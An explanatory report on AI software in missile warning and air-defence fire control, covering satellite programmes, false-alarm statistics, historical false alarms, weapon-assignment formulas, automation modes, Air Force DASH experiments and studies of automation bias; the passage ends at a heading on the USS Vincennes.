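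Software can predict a ballistic missile's impact area mostly from physics. For a glide vehicle, it can forecast only a wide region, because the vehicle can manoeuvre. A vehicle that accelerates sideways at twice the acceleration of gravity for 100 seconds ends up about 100 kilometres off its original course. A trained model could narrow the region by learning how such vehicles usually fly, but only if an enemy flies them in war as it did in tests.

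### What the Pentagon has ordered and what anyone has measured

In September, DIU sought a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports. Military Times reports that DIU wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. If the five-second limit also applies to bursts, the software would have to process a gigabyte per second, about 2,000 times the normal rate. Bursts are most likely during a large raid, when a crew has no time to wait for a backlog to clear.

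The difference between five seconds and two hardly matters to a president who has several minutes, but it could matter a great deal to a crew in Seoul that has only six seconds. The only accuracy requirement Military Times quotes is a demand for "significant" improvements over existing systems. A tool could therefore display the wrong classification after two seconds and still meet the time limit.

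The main new US software for warning satellites, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is already in use. Its early development went badly enough that the Space Force split it into four programs (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first piece, the computers and operating system that the rest runs on, reached operators in April 2024. The software that processes the satellite data followed on 23 September 2025, when the Space Force accepted it for use by a warning squadron in Colorado.

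AI has been part of the plan for years. An engineer at Raytheon, an early contractor, told Fox News that the company was building in "deterministic" AI, which compares incoming data with known patterns, and "non-deterministic" AI for deeper analysis. SciTec (2025), which wrote the accepted processing software, says it uses machine learning "throughout the stack" and can detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, also claims better accuracy and faster detection. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of seconds saved. Lowering the detection threshold finds fainter missiles but also causes more false alarms, so a claim of greater sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate.

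In October 2026, SciTec's owner, Firefly Aerospace, said that FORGE now also used data from a test satellite with a wide field of view, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. More satellites mean more alerts for operators to check, and a budget summary on HigherGov lists managing operators' workload as a purpose of the AI. That aim is more modest than finding stealthier missiles, and the Space Force could test it fairly easily by counting the alerts each shift has to handle.

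GAO reported that SDA had planned a test in which its first satellites would find advanced threats, such as hypersonic weapons, without being told where to look. SDA replaced that test with a series of smaller demonstrations, partly because calibrating the satellites took longer than expected. An SDA official told GAO that the satellites had tracked a short-range ballistic missile through its whole flight and sent raw data to the ground. This is evidence of tracking, but for the class of missile whose path is easiest to predict.

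GAO also found that SDA had overestimated how mature some of its technology was. Raytheon, which had agreed to build seven of the satellites, asked to end the contract after finding that it needed much more software than it had planned, including software to keep a satellite working when it loses its connection to the ground. SDA and Raytheon then removed the seven satellites from the contract.

In July 2026 the Space Development Agency (SDA) announced agreements worth about $1.75 billion for 36 more satellites to support Golden Dome. An earlier order covered 72 satellites, which the SDA plans to launch in fiscal year 2029, with half of their payloads intended for missile defence. The military wants these payloads to supply data of "fire control quality", which Breaking Defense (2026) explains as data precise enough in space and time to enable a hit. In an April plan, the SDA (2026) promises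 continuous stereo coverage of the globe only with this later generation.

Other satellites will fly in medium orbits, between the low and the high ones. According to ExecutiveGov's *SSC Completes CDR for Epoch 2 Missile Warning Satellites*, 12 are already in orbit and the next ten have passed a design review. Their ground system is at an earlier stage. The contractor Kratos completed a review of the system's requirements in November 2026, according to Singsit's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (2026).

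Software can't make up for gaps in satellite coverage, and coverage of the far north, which missiles from Russia would cross, is in dispute. The Space Force requested no money for two dedicated polar satellites in fiscal 2027 because it expects satellites in low and medium orbits to cover the region. A House committee's bill would restore $415 million, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

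Some published comparisons of AI-equipped and conventional defences rest on assumed performance, not measurements. *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025) reports that AI-equipped defences beat conventional ones on detection speed, false alarms and interceptions, by margins far too large to be chance, but Rahman chose the success rates himself. In one simulation he gave the AI system an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile and the conventional system 50 per cent. Out of 100 missiles, the AI system stopped 70 and the conventional system 55. He also assumed that the AI system would raise false alarms more often, at a rate of 0.5 against 0.15, yet reported that it raised far fewer.

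### What a single alarm is worth

DIU wants alerts to carry a confidence score, but such a score can mislead even when the classifier is good. If developers train a model on equal numbers of missiles and harmless events, a well-calibrated score of 99 per cent means that a missile is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the observed data. In operation, real attacks are far rarer than in the training set, so the chance that the alert is an attack is much lower than 99 per cent.

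Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how to combine the two:

odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate gives 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from one in a million to about 990 in a million, or about a 0.1 per cent chance that the alarm is real. Over a million days, the sensor would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one true one.

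Detection by a second sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 990 again, which raises the probability to about 50 per cent. Dual phenomenology relies on this calculation, which holds only if whatever causes a false alarm in one sensor has no effect on the other. With these numbers, waiting for the radar to confirm the warning makes it about 500 times more likely to be true.

An AI model that re-reads the satellite's data is not a second sensor of this kind, because if sunlight on a cloud has produced a row of bright spots, the model receives the same spots. If the model agrees with 99 per cent of true alarms and clears half of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 0.99 / 0.5, or about two. The table gives the probability that an alarm is real under each arrangement.

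| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | One sensor | One sensor, with an AI model agreeing from the same data | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 95% | 99.99% |

Sparing operators half of the false alarms is still worth doing. But a commander who hears "the satellite reports an attack and the AI confirms it" may count two confirmations. On an ordinary day, that mistake would lead the commander to put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent when it was 0.2 per cent.

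The table's bottom row describes a crisis, in which one sensor's alarm is already 91 per cent likely to be real. Nearly all of the added certainty comes from the belief that an attack was already fairly likely, since the sensor is no better than it was in peacetime. No sensor measures that likelihood, so officials have to estimate it from intelligence and politics. If the true chance that day were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the same alarm would be about as likely to be false as real. A confidence score that included the officials' estimate would mix it with the sensor's evidence, so it would be safer to show the two separately.

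Even a satellite and a radar are not fully independent if their reports pass through the same computers. Suppose that one false alarm in 100 starts in the shared equipment and shows up as a report from both sensors. On an ordinary day, two agreeing reports would then be about 8 per cent likely to be real, instead of 50 per cent if the sensors were fully independent.

### Four false alarms

Shared equipment caused two of the best-known false alarms. In one, on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computer system. The Air Force sent up fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and determined in about six minutes that the alarm was false.

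On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The cause was a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. To keep the lines in use, NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. The doubt lasted only minutes because the sensors were again detecting nothing. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to the chip.

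The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began when sunlight reflecting off high clouds lined up with a satellite's view of American missile fields, and the software treated the bright spots as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, relied on his own reasoning to report a false alarm within minutes, but he later said it took about 23 minutes before he was sure. Soviet radars found no warheads, and nothing landed.

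On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its climb resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, although some specialists doubt that the alarm went so far. The Russians needed several more minutes of tracking to establish that the rocket was no threat.

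A trained clutter filter might have helped in 1983 if its training data had included the same alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, but the satellite system was still new, so few such recordings would have existed. In 1995 the radar detected the flight correctly, but the crew needed Norway's notice of the launch. In the 1979 and 1980 cases, a model that read the warning messages would have received the same false reports of an attack as the officers. A simple fixed rule that compared each message with the sensor data behind it and flagged any mismatch would have been more useful.

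Time spent checking whether a warning is real also leaves less time to decide how to respond. A six-minute check is workable when a missile is launched from Russia, but the submarine missiles that worried Reagan could have landed before officers finished checking with the sensor sites.

### Training data for a war that has not happened

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a debate over whether trained models belong in nuclear warning at all. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked for the defence company Anduril, argued that AI should speed up pattern recognition, classification and flight-path calculation. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policies on autonomy in weapons, asked in reply, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?"

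Scharre, like CSET, warns that AI systems tend to fail when they meet something outside their training data. He points out that self-driving cars still crash, even though their developers have abundant data. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, when propeller-driven aircraft dropped the bombs, so a nuclear crisis is the kind of situation in which he expects a model to fail badly. The failure may come after years of good results in peacetime have led operators to trust the model too much.

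Tests, exercises and simulations supply some data, and quite a lot for detection. A rocket's flame looks the same to a satellite whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. Countries test long-range missiles and launch space rockets with similar engines. Wars add more examples. According to a Lockheed Martin statement carried by I-Connect007, the current US satellites detected hundreds of missiles launched at Israel in 2024. If a system detects 300 launches in a row, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 100 launches of that kind. Mineiro's case is strong for detection.

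Operators can also test for false alarms, but they need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years, to show with the same confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 days. They can shorten the wait by running the software on old recordings, though they would have to repeat that test after each update that changes the model. SciTec presents continuous updates as an advantage of FORGE, so the re-testing would have to be continuous as well.

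Simulated attacks are a weaker substitute for data from real ones because they contain only what their designers thought of. Developers can generate a thousand raids with invented decoys, and the model will learn to recognize those decoys. If the enemy's real decoys behave differently, a high score on the simulated raids is a poor guide to how the model will perform. Realistic exercise data can also be mistaken for a real attack, as happened with a training scenario in November 1979.

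Scharre's objection therefore applies most strongly to the later judgements. There are no recordings of hundreds of intercontinental missiles arriving together with their wartime decoys, or of a government starting a nuclear war with a small first salvo. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 depended on what he expected an American first strike to look like. A model trained on tests and conventional raids could have detected that the bright spots looked like launches, but it would have had no examples of how a nuclear war begins.

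## How software recommends which missiles to shoot at

Once the software has a track and a predicted impact point for each incoming object, an air-defence crew has to decide which ones to fire at. Threat ranking orders the objects by danger and urgency, and weapon assignment then matches interceptors to them. The mathematics behind both is decades old, and the results depend heavily on numbers that people enter before the attack.

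### Ranking the threats

To rank objects, the software first sets aside those that pose no threat. Iron Dome, an Israeli defence system against short-range rockets, normally does not fire at rockets it predicts will land in open country. The software then estimates how much damage each remaining object could do and how soon the crew has to act.

The object that will land first is not always the most urgent, because the interceptor also needs time to reach its target. If a drone is 90 seconds from a base and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the crew has 75 seconds to fire. If a ballistic missile is 120 seconds away and the interceptor needs 60 seconds, the crew has only 60 seconds to fire, even though the missile will land 30 seconds after the drone.

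Threats are harder to rank when an attack combines drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) addresses dense attacks of this kind with multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that score each option on several weighted criteria. Somebody has to choose the weights, and if urgency counts for too much, a cheap drone 20 seconds away can rank above a ballistic missile heading for a barracks.

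### The assignment formula

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* traces the mathematical problem of weapon assignment to a 1958 paper by Manne. The standard version, which *New Advances in Solving the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* sets out, is to choose the numbers xᵢⱼ that minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

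Here Vⱼ is the value at risk from incoming missile j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type i destroys that missile, and xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors of type i that the crew sends at it. The product Πᵢ is the chance that all of those interceptors miss. Multiplying it by Vⱼ gives the expected loss from that missile, and the sum Σⱼ adds these losses across all the missiles. The crew cannot send more interceptors of any type than it has.

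In a simple example, three missiles are heading for a command post worth 10, a fuel depot worth 5 and a warehouse worth 1. The battery has three interceptors, and each has an 80% chance of hitting its target. The table compares four ways to use them.

| Interceptors for command post, depot, warehouse | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 2 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.2 |
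| 3, 0, 0 | 0.08 + 5 + 1 = 6.08 |

The software would recommend two interceptors for the command post, one for the depot and none for the warehouse, because no other plan has a lower expected loss. But an average of 1.24 missiles get through under this plan, including the one aimed at the warehouse, which is certain to land. If the crew fired one interceptor at each missile, an average of 0.6 would get through.

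The software leaves the warehouse undefended only because somebody gave it a value of 1. It would do the same at 1.9, but at 2.1 it would recommend one interceptor for each missile. In the US military, commanders approve a list of defended sites before an operation, which requires deciding how an air base compares with, say, a nearby town. An operator who sees "no engagement recommended" beside a track may have no time to ask how the town got its value.

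A ranking alone would not have produced the right plan. If the three targets were worth 10, 9 and 8, the missiles would rank in the same order, but not shooting at the lowest-ranked one would raise the expected loss from 5.4 to 10.2.

### When the inputs are wrong

The hit probability matters as much as the values. In the example, the software recommends the second interceptor for the command post only if the hit probability entered for each interceptor is below 0.9. If engineers have entered 0.95 and the true figure is 0.8, the software will recommend one interceptor for each missile. The crew will then expect an average loss of 0.8, but the actual average will be 3.2.

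Multiplying the chances of a miss also assumes the misses are independent. Suppose that in one case out of ten the software has mistaken a decoy for the warhead, so every interceptor flies at the wrong object. If each interceptor still hits 80 per cent of the time overall, a second one cuts the chance of a miss from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, instead of 4. The recommended plan would then have an expected loss of about 3.1, only slightly better than firing one interceptor at each missile. Confirming that the track is a warhead may therefore be worth more than firing again.

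The basic formula also treats the attack as a single event, although an enemy may fire again. If the crew keeps the third interceptor in reserve, the expected loss from the three missiles rises from 2.4 to 4. If another missile then attacks the command post, the reserve interceptor cuts the expected loss there from 10 to 2. Keeping it in reserve therefore lowers the total expected loss if the chance of this second attack is above 20 per cent. The commander estimates that chance from intelligence about the enemy's stocks and plans.

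If a crew has time for two interceptor flights and a check in between, it can fire one interceptor and launch a second only if the first misses. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, the missile has the same 4 per cent chance of getting through as when the crew fires two together, but the crew uses 1.2 interceptors on average instead of two. Early warning can therefore save interceptors as well as give people time to think.

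If all the interceptors are alike, software can find the best plan by assigning them one at a time, each to the missile where it reduces the expected loss most. That takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no machine learning. The problem becomes much harder when several batteries have different interceptors, because each may have a different chance of hitting each missile. With 20 such interceptors, 20 missiles and the option to hold any interceptor back, the number of possible plans has 27 digits. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported in 2007 that no existing method could find a guaranteed best answer even at that size. Developers therefore often use shortcuts that find a good plan quickly. For a crew with seconds left, a slightly imperfect plan is probably less dangerous than a wrong hit probability or a misclassified track.

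### Who presses the button

Patriot crews can choose how much of the firing to automate. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends an engagement and an operator has to approve it before an interceptor launches. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks that meet preset conditions unless an operator stops it. The software can also handle ballistic missiles automatically while leaving aircraft to the operator.

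Before using the Aegis combat system, a warship's crew writes rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements, about the speed, direction and distance of the tracks that the system may engage. In its semi-automatic settings, the system prepares the shot and a person releases it. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that fits the rules unless a person intervenes. The human is then "on the loop", supervising the system instead of approving each shot, and the crew makes most of its judgements when it writes the rules.

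Large salvos push crews towards the automatic setting because shots awaiting approval pile up. Suppose that a new missile comes within reach every two seconds, that an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, and that a shot is useful only within 30 seconds of the missile's appearance. The operator falls three seconds further behind with each missile. The ninth approval comes 29 seconds after its missile appeared, but the tenth comes after 32 seconds, which is too late. Even an operator who needed only three seconds per approval would be too late from the twenty-ninth missile on.

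Automatic fire can waste interceptors. If a battery has 32 ready and its rules require two for every qualifying track, an enemy can use them all up with 16 decoys. Automatic fire can also hit friendly aircraft that fit the rules. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system had classified them as missiles. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles reduces this risk, since few friendly aircraft follow a similar steep path down from the edge of space, but it helps less in a mixed raid like the one in which Kuwaiti defences shot down three American F-15s.

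Crews can also approve a plan for a group of missiles. One approval might cover every ballistic missile heading for an airfield, with a limit on the number of interceptors used. This would clear the backlog in the example. The operator would still decide whether the raid was real and the airfield worth defending, but would no longer check each track.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) tied the level of automation to the time available. They divided an engagement into steps, from finding the threat to assessing the result, gave each step a share of the time that the incoming weapon allowed, and ran simulations. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in two moderate-stress scenarios, and the high-stress scenario was fully automated.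 This was an early attempt to work out when a crew should hand over to automation, but it left for future work measuring how long people take to decide and simulating several engagements at once, and whether a backlog forms depends on both decision time and the number of simultaneous engagements.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures on AI advice to its battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, than are available for air-defence crews. They come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. In each, companies and a team of military programmers build software alongside the battle managers who will use it, and the organisers compare how crews perform in simulated combat with and without the software.

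In April 2025 the US Air Force's first DASH experiment tested software that works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an object on the screen. Four companies and a military team took part alongside American and Canadian battle managers, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. The Air Force reported that decisions came seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

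The second DASH, in July 2025, came closest to weapon assignment. Six companies and the military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon against an identified target. The scenario was an attack into enemy airspace, but the available weapons included destroyers and THAAD, an Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), whose reporter watched part of the event. The software gave the battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons.

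Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. Claude and Ohlund were probably measuring different things. The software took about eight seconds to produce a list, while a 16-fold gain would cut 16 minutes to one, which could include time for a person to read the list and choose from it. The one-minute figure would be more relevant to a missile-defence crew.

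Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. At five seconds each, a person would need more than eight hours to check one tool's solutions. An operator reads only the top of the list, so the most useful statistic would be how often the top recommendation was right. According to the Department of War's release, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and the share of one tool's solutions that were valid would have risen from 70 per cent to more than 90 with a single fix.

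Claude was more cautious and said that some recommendations were not workable. In his example, the software might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target's heat from the weapon. The assignment formula would then use a clear-sky hit probability when the true one was close to zero, and the recommendation could still look sensible on the screen.

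The third DASH, in September 2025, tested software that drafts whole plans, including the route, fuel and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The software took less than a minute per plan, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the plans drafted by the best tools, 97 per cent were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

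That comparison favours the software because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The release gives no average for the tools, no number of trials and no definition of "viable". The 48 per cent may also be partly due to people's unfamiliarity with some of the weapons. After the second DASH, one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software that reminds people of options outside their own service would still be valuable, but a Patriot crew would gain less from it because they already know their own interceptors.

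Two more experiments followed in 2026. In May, the Air Force joined three kinds of tool from the earlier events into one chain, so that one program's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, which is still about ten minutes per task. The release doesn't give the share of plans that were workable. That share matters more for a chain because errors accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the output in between, the final answer is right about 73 per cent of the time. Ohlund later described only "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) because the analysis was still under way.

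A Space Force officer led the crew in July 2026. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the host unit's veterans wrote the scenarios and changed the rules of engagement while the crew was working. The release reports that software measured each run in real time, but it doesn't give the speeds or say what share of the plans were workable.

### What a scripted test leaves out

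Nearly all of these figures come from people with an interest in the programme's success. Ohlund supplied most of them, and Henley works in public affairs for the wing behind the experiments. The Air Force asked DefenseScoop not to name the companies in the second DASH, so outsiders cannot compare its results with a product the military later buys. The figures may still be accurate, and Claude's criticism also came from inside the programme.

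The design has weaknesses too. In the May 2026 experiment, the captain compared how his team worked with the tool to how it had worked without it a week earlier. A crew will usually be faster after a week of practice, with or without new software. The developers also watched the crews and improved the tools during the fortnight. The final runs therefore tested the software on the kind of problem the developers had just been studying, whereas an enemy would try to present a different kind.

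The simulation in the third DASH could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. This left out the kind of detail that had caused trouble in Claude's example. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but it is hard to tell how rare they are without knowing the number of trials.

The biggest difference between these cases and a missile raid is the time available. In the second and third DASH, battle managers needed roughly 10 to 19 minutes per problem without help, and the captain's team in May 2026 needed up to an hour for one task. The Patriot crew at Al Udeid had about two minutes for a whole raid. A tool that answers in eight seconds would fit into those two minutes, but one that drafts a plan in just under a minute would use nearly half the time before anyone had checked the plan.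 Breaking Defense (2026) notes that generating possible plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, so speeding up that step may not speed up the whole process by the same factor.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the US missile shield, will need weapon assignment on a larger scale. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that the programme's head wanted AI to speed up decisions. It also reported that senior military leaders expected AI to play a key role in the command-and-control system, which was still taking shape. These are stated intentions, and they leave open whether AI would rank threats, recommend shots or fire.

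Software could help most with coordinating the layers of a missile defence. If an interceptor in orbit has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a missile and one on the ground has an 80 per cent chance against any survivor, one missile in ten gets through on average. If the orbital interceptor succeeds, the ground battery can save its shot for another missile. The software has to pass each result to the next layer in time and keep choosing among different interceptors, which is the difficult version of the assignment problem.

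Orbital interceptors have to fire before a rocket's impact point is settled, so the software cannot look up the value of the place the rocket will hit. Officials would have to set a value in advance based on the launch site and type of rocket, for example by treating every large missile from a known missile field as a threat to a city. A test launch of a large missile from that field would then get the same value.

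## How people judge machine advice when seconds remain

When software recommends a shot, the operator can accept the advice, reject it or look for more evidence. An operator who has no time to look can only decide whether to trust the software. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, can then lead the operator to fire at a friendly aircraft because the software has labelled it a missile, or to ignore a real missile because the software hasn't flagged it.

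Following the machine's advice is often sensible, since it may be right more often than an unaided operator. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that operators check advice less when software combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, as a weapon-assignment tool does. They also note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapon systems but not software that only recommends targets.

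### The five-second minimum

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The group argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and gain little from looking for longer than about seven. It also sets a ceiling of about ten seconds, after which it thinks waiting has real drawbacks.

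The figures of three and seven come from research on drivers who take back control from self-driving cars. The upper limit comes from a military study of aids for telling friend from foe. In that study, people identified targets less accurately when position reports arrived about ten seconds late. The result concerns old data, so it doesn't show that people with live data do worse when they think for longer.

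A longer paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting commanders waive the minimum time if they notify Congress. It also exempts defences against incoming munitions, because physics sets the time available to them. The exemption makes sense for a captain who has six seconds to decide about a sea-skimming missile, since the minimum would use up nearly all of them. But it also means the rule would apply to missile-defence crews mainly when they fire at aircraft.

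### What the driving studies measured

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, of motorway traffic. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own car.

After three seconds, people placed cars in the correct lane about as well as they did with more time. They needed about seven seconds to get the number of cars right and up to 12 to get the positions right. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. The seven-second figure is therefore the time people need to see what is there, and they need much longer to judge how it is moving.

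Other driving studies give different numbers. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers took back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. Lu and colleagues reported that these drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice the hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. They concluded that nobody can recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time people need depends heavily on how complex the traffic is. EE World describes a study in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening.

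Missile crews may need less time than these drivers because they train for the task, usually know that an attack is possible, and have software that calculates speed, which the drivers were slowest to judge. But crews may also need more time, since they may face dozens of tracks and the clips showed only four or six cars. Lu and colleagues tested young people at an engineering university who had no other task to do, and warned that their results might underestimate the time needed in practice.

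A driver also looks at the road itself, whereas an operator looks at what software has made of the sensor data. Five more seconds looking at a wrong symbol may not help unless the operator has another source, such as a radio call, a second radar or a reply from the aircraft. Operators also can't rely on feeling ready. In Lu and colleagues' test, participants who said they had enough time did no better than those who said they hadn't.

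### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether people rely less on a machine if they have to answer first. Online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle.

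In an experiment with 159 people, participants under time pressure who had no AI scored 0.59 out of 1 and took 41 seconds per puzzle. Those who saw the AI's advice first scored 0.72 in 39 seconds, and those who answered before seeing it scored 0.75 in 56 seconds. On puzzles where the advice was wrong or second-best, people who saw it first gave the same answer as the AI 56 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who answered first.

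That gap became statistically significant in a larger experiment, in which 316 people worked either with the countdown or without it for the whole session. Under the countdown, showing the advice first made people faster but led them to copy more bad answers. Without the countdown, the order made no significant difference. In the earlier experiment, everyone had alternated between the two conditions, and people who had worked under the countdown stayed fast after it was removed. Crews who always drill at top speed might likewise keep rushing when they have time to spare.

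In the 159-person study, forming one's own view first took about 17 seconds. A crew with 70 seconds could do that for one important decision, but not for each of ten missiles. The experiments also point to a remedy that takes less time. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would rely heavily on the AI in the second half, so an army might be able to test for this tendency when it selects and trains operators.

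The table puts the timings together. None of them comes from a missile crew.

| Time | What people managed | What they still lacked | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Which lane each car was in | The number of cars, their exact positions and speeds | Lu and colleagues |
| 7 to 12 s | The number of cars and their positions | Reliable judgement of relative speed | Lu and colleagues |
| About 40 s | A puzzle solved with AI advice in view | Independence from bad advice | Swaroop and colleagues |
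| About 55 s | Their own answer, then a review of the advice | Full independence, since they still copied 42 per cent of bad advice | Swaroop and colleagues |

### Trained people and urgent decisions

Logic puzzles are a poor substitute for tasks people have trained for. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator and asked them to choose where to land in an emergency. The pilots were split into four groups of eight. The first group used a plain table of nearby airports, and the second used the same table with recommendations from a hand-tuned scoring formula. The third had "continuous support", which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but gave no recommendation. The fourth had continuous support and then a recommendation during the emergency.

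When an engine failed, all three groups with software support decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than the pilots with the plain table, although the gain from recommendations alone fell just short of statistical significance. In the most urgent case, a passenger with a suspected heart attack, none of the three groups was significantly faster than the pilots with the plain table. Pilots without support quickly checked the nearest airport, while pilots who received an unexpected recommendation had to verify it. Those who had continuous support before the recommendation were about 82 seconds faster than those with the recommendation alone, though that difference was also of borderline significance.

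Recommendations also narrowed what the pilots considered. In a third case, Hamburg airport had closed and the software recommended Hanover without allowing for the other aircraft that would divert there. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight using the plain table. The size of the effect is uncertain with groups this small, but the pilots were professionals working on a realistic problem, and they had been told what the software left out.

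The timing of the help is the part of this study that is useful to a missile crew. In the minutes between a satellite's warning and the battery's own radar track, software could show the crew which friendly aircraft are airborne, which sensors are faulty and what a real attack would look like. When a recommendation arrived, the crew would check it against information it already had.

Rehearsal may help as well. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians and reviewed research on decisions under stress for *From 911 to Hospital*. They describe a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklists, while their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. During an attack, a crew is therefore more likely to complete a short check it has practised hundreds of times than to follow an instruction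 to think critically about the software.

Experience with AI also affects trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The respondents were members of the public, but the result gives reason to doubt that one short training course would make an operator a better judge of the software.

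### USS Vincennes, 1988

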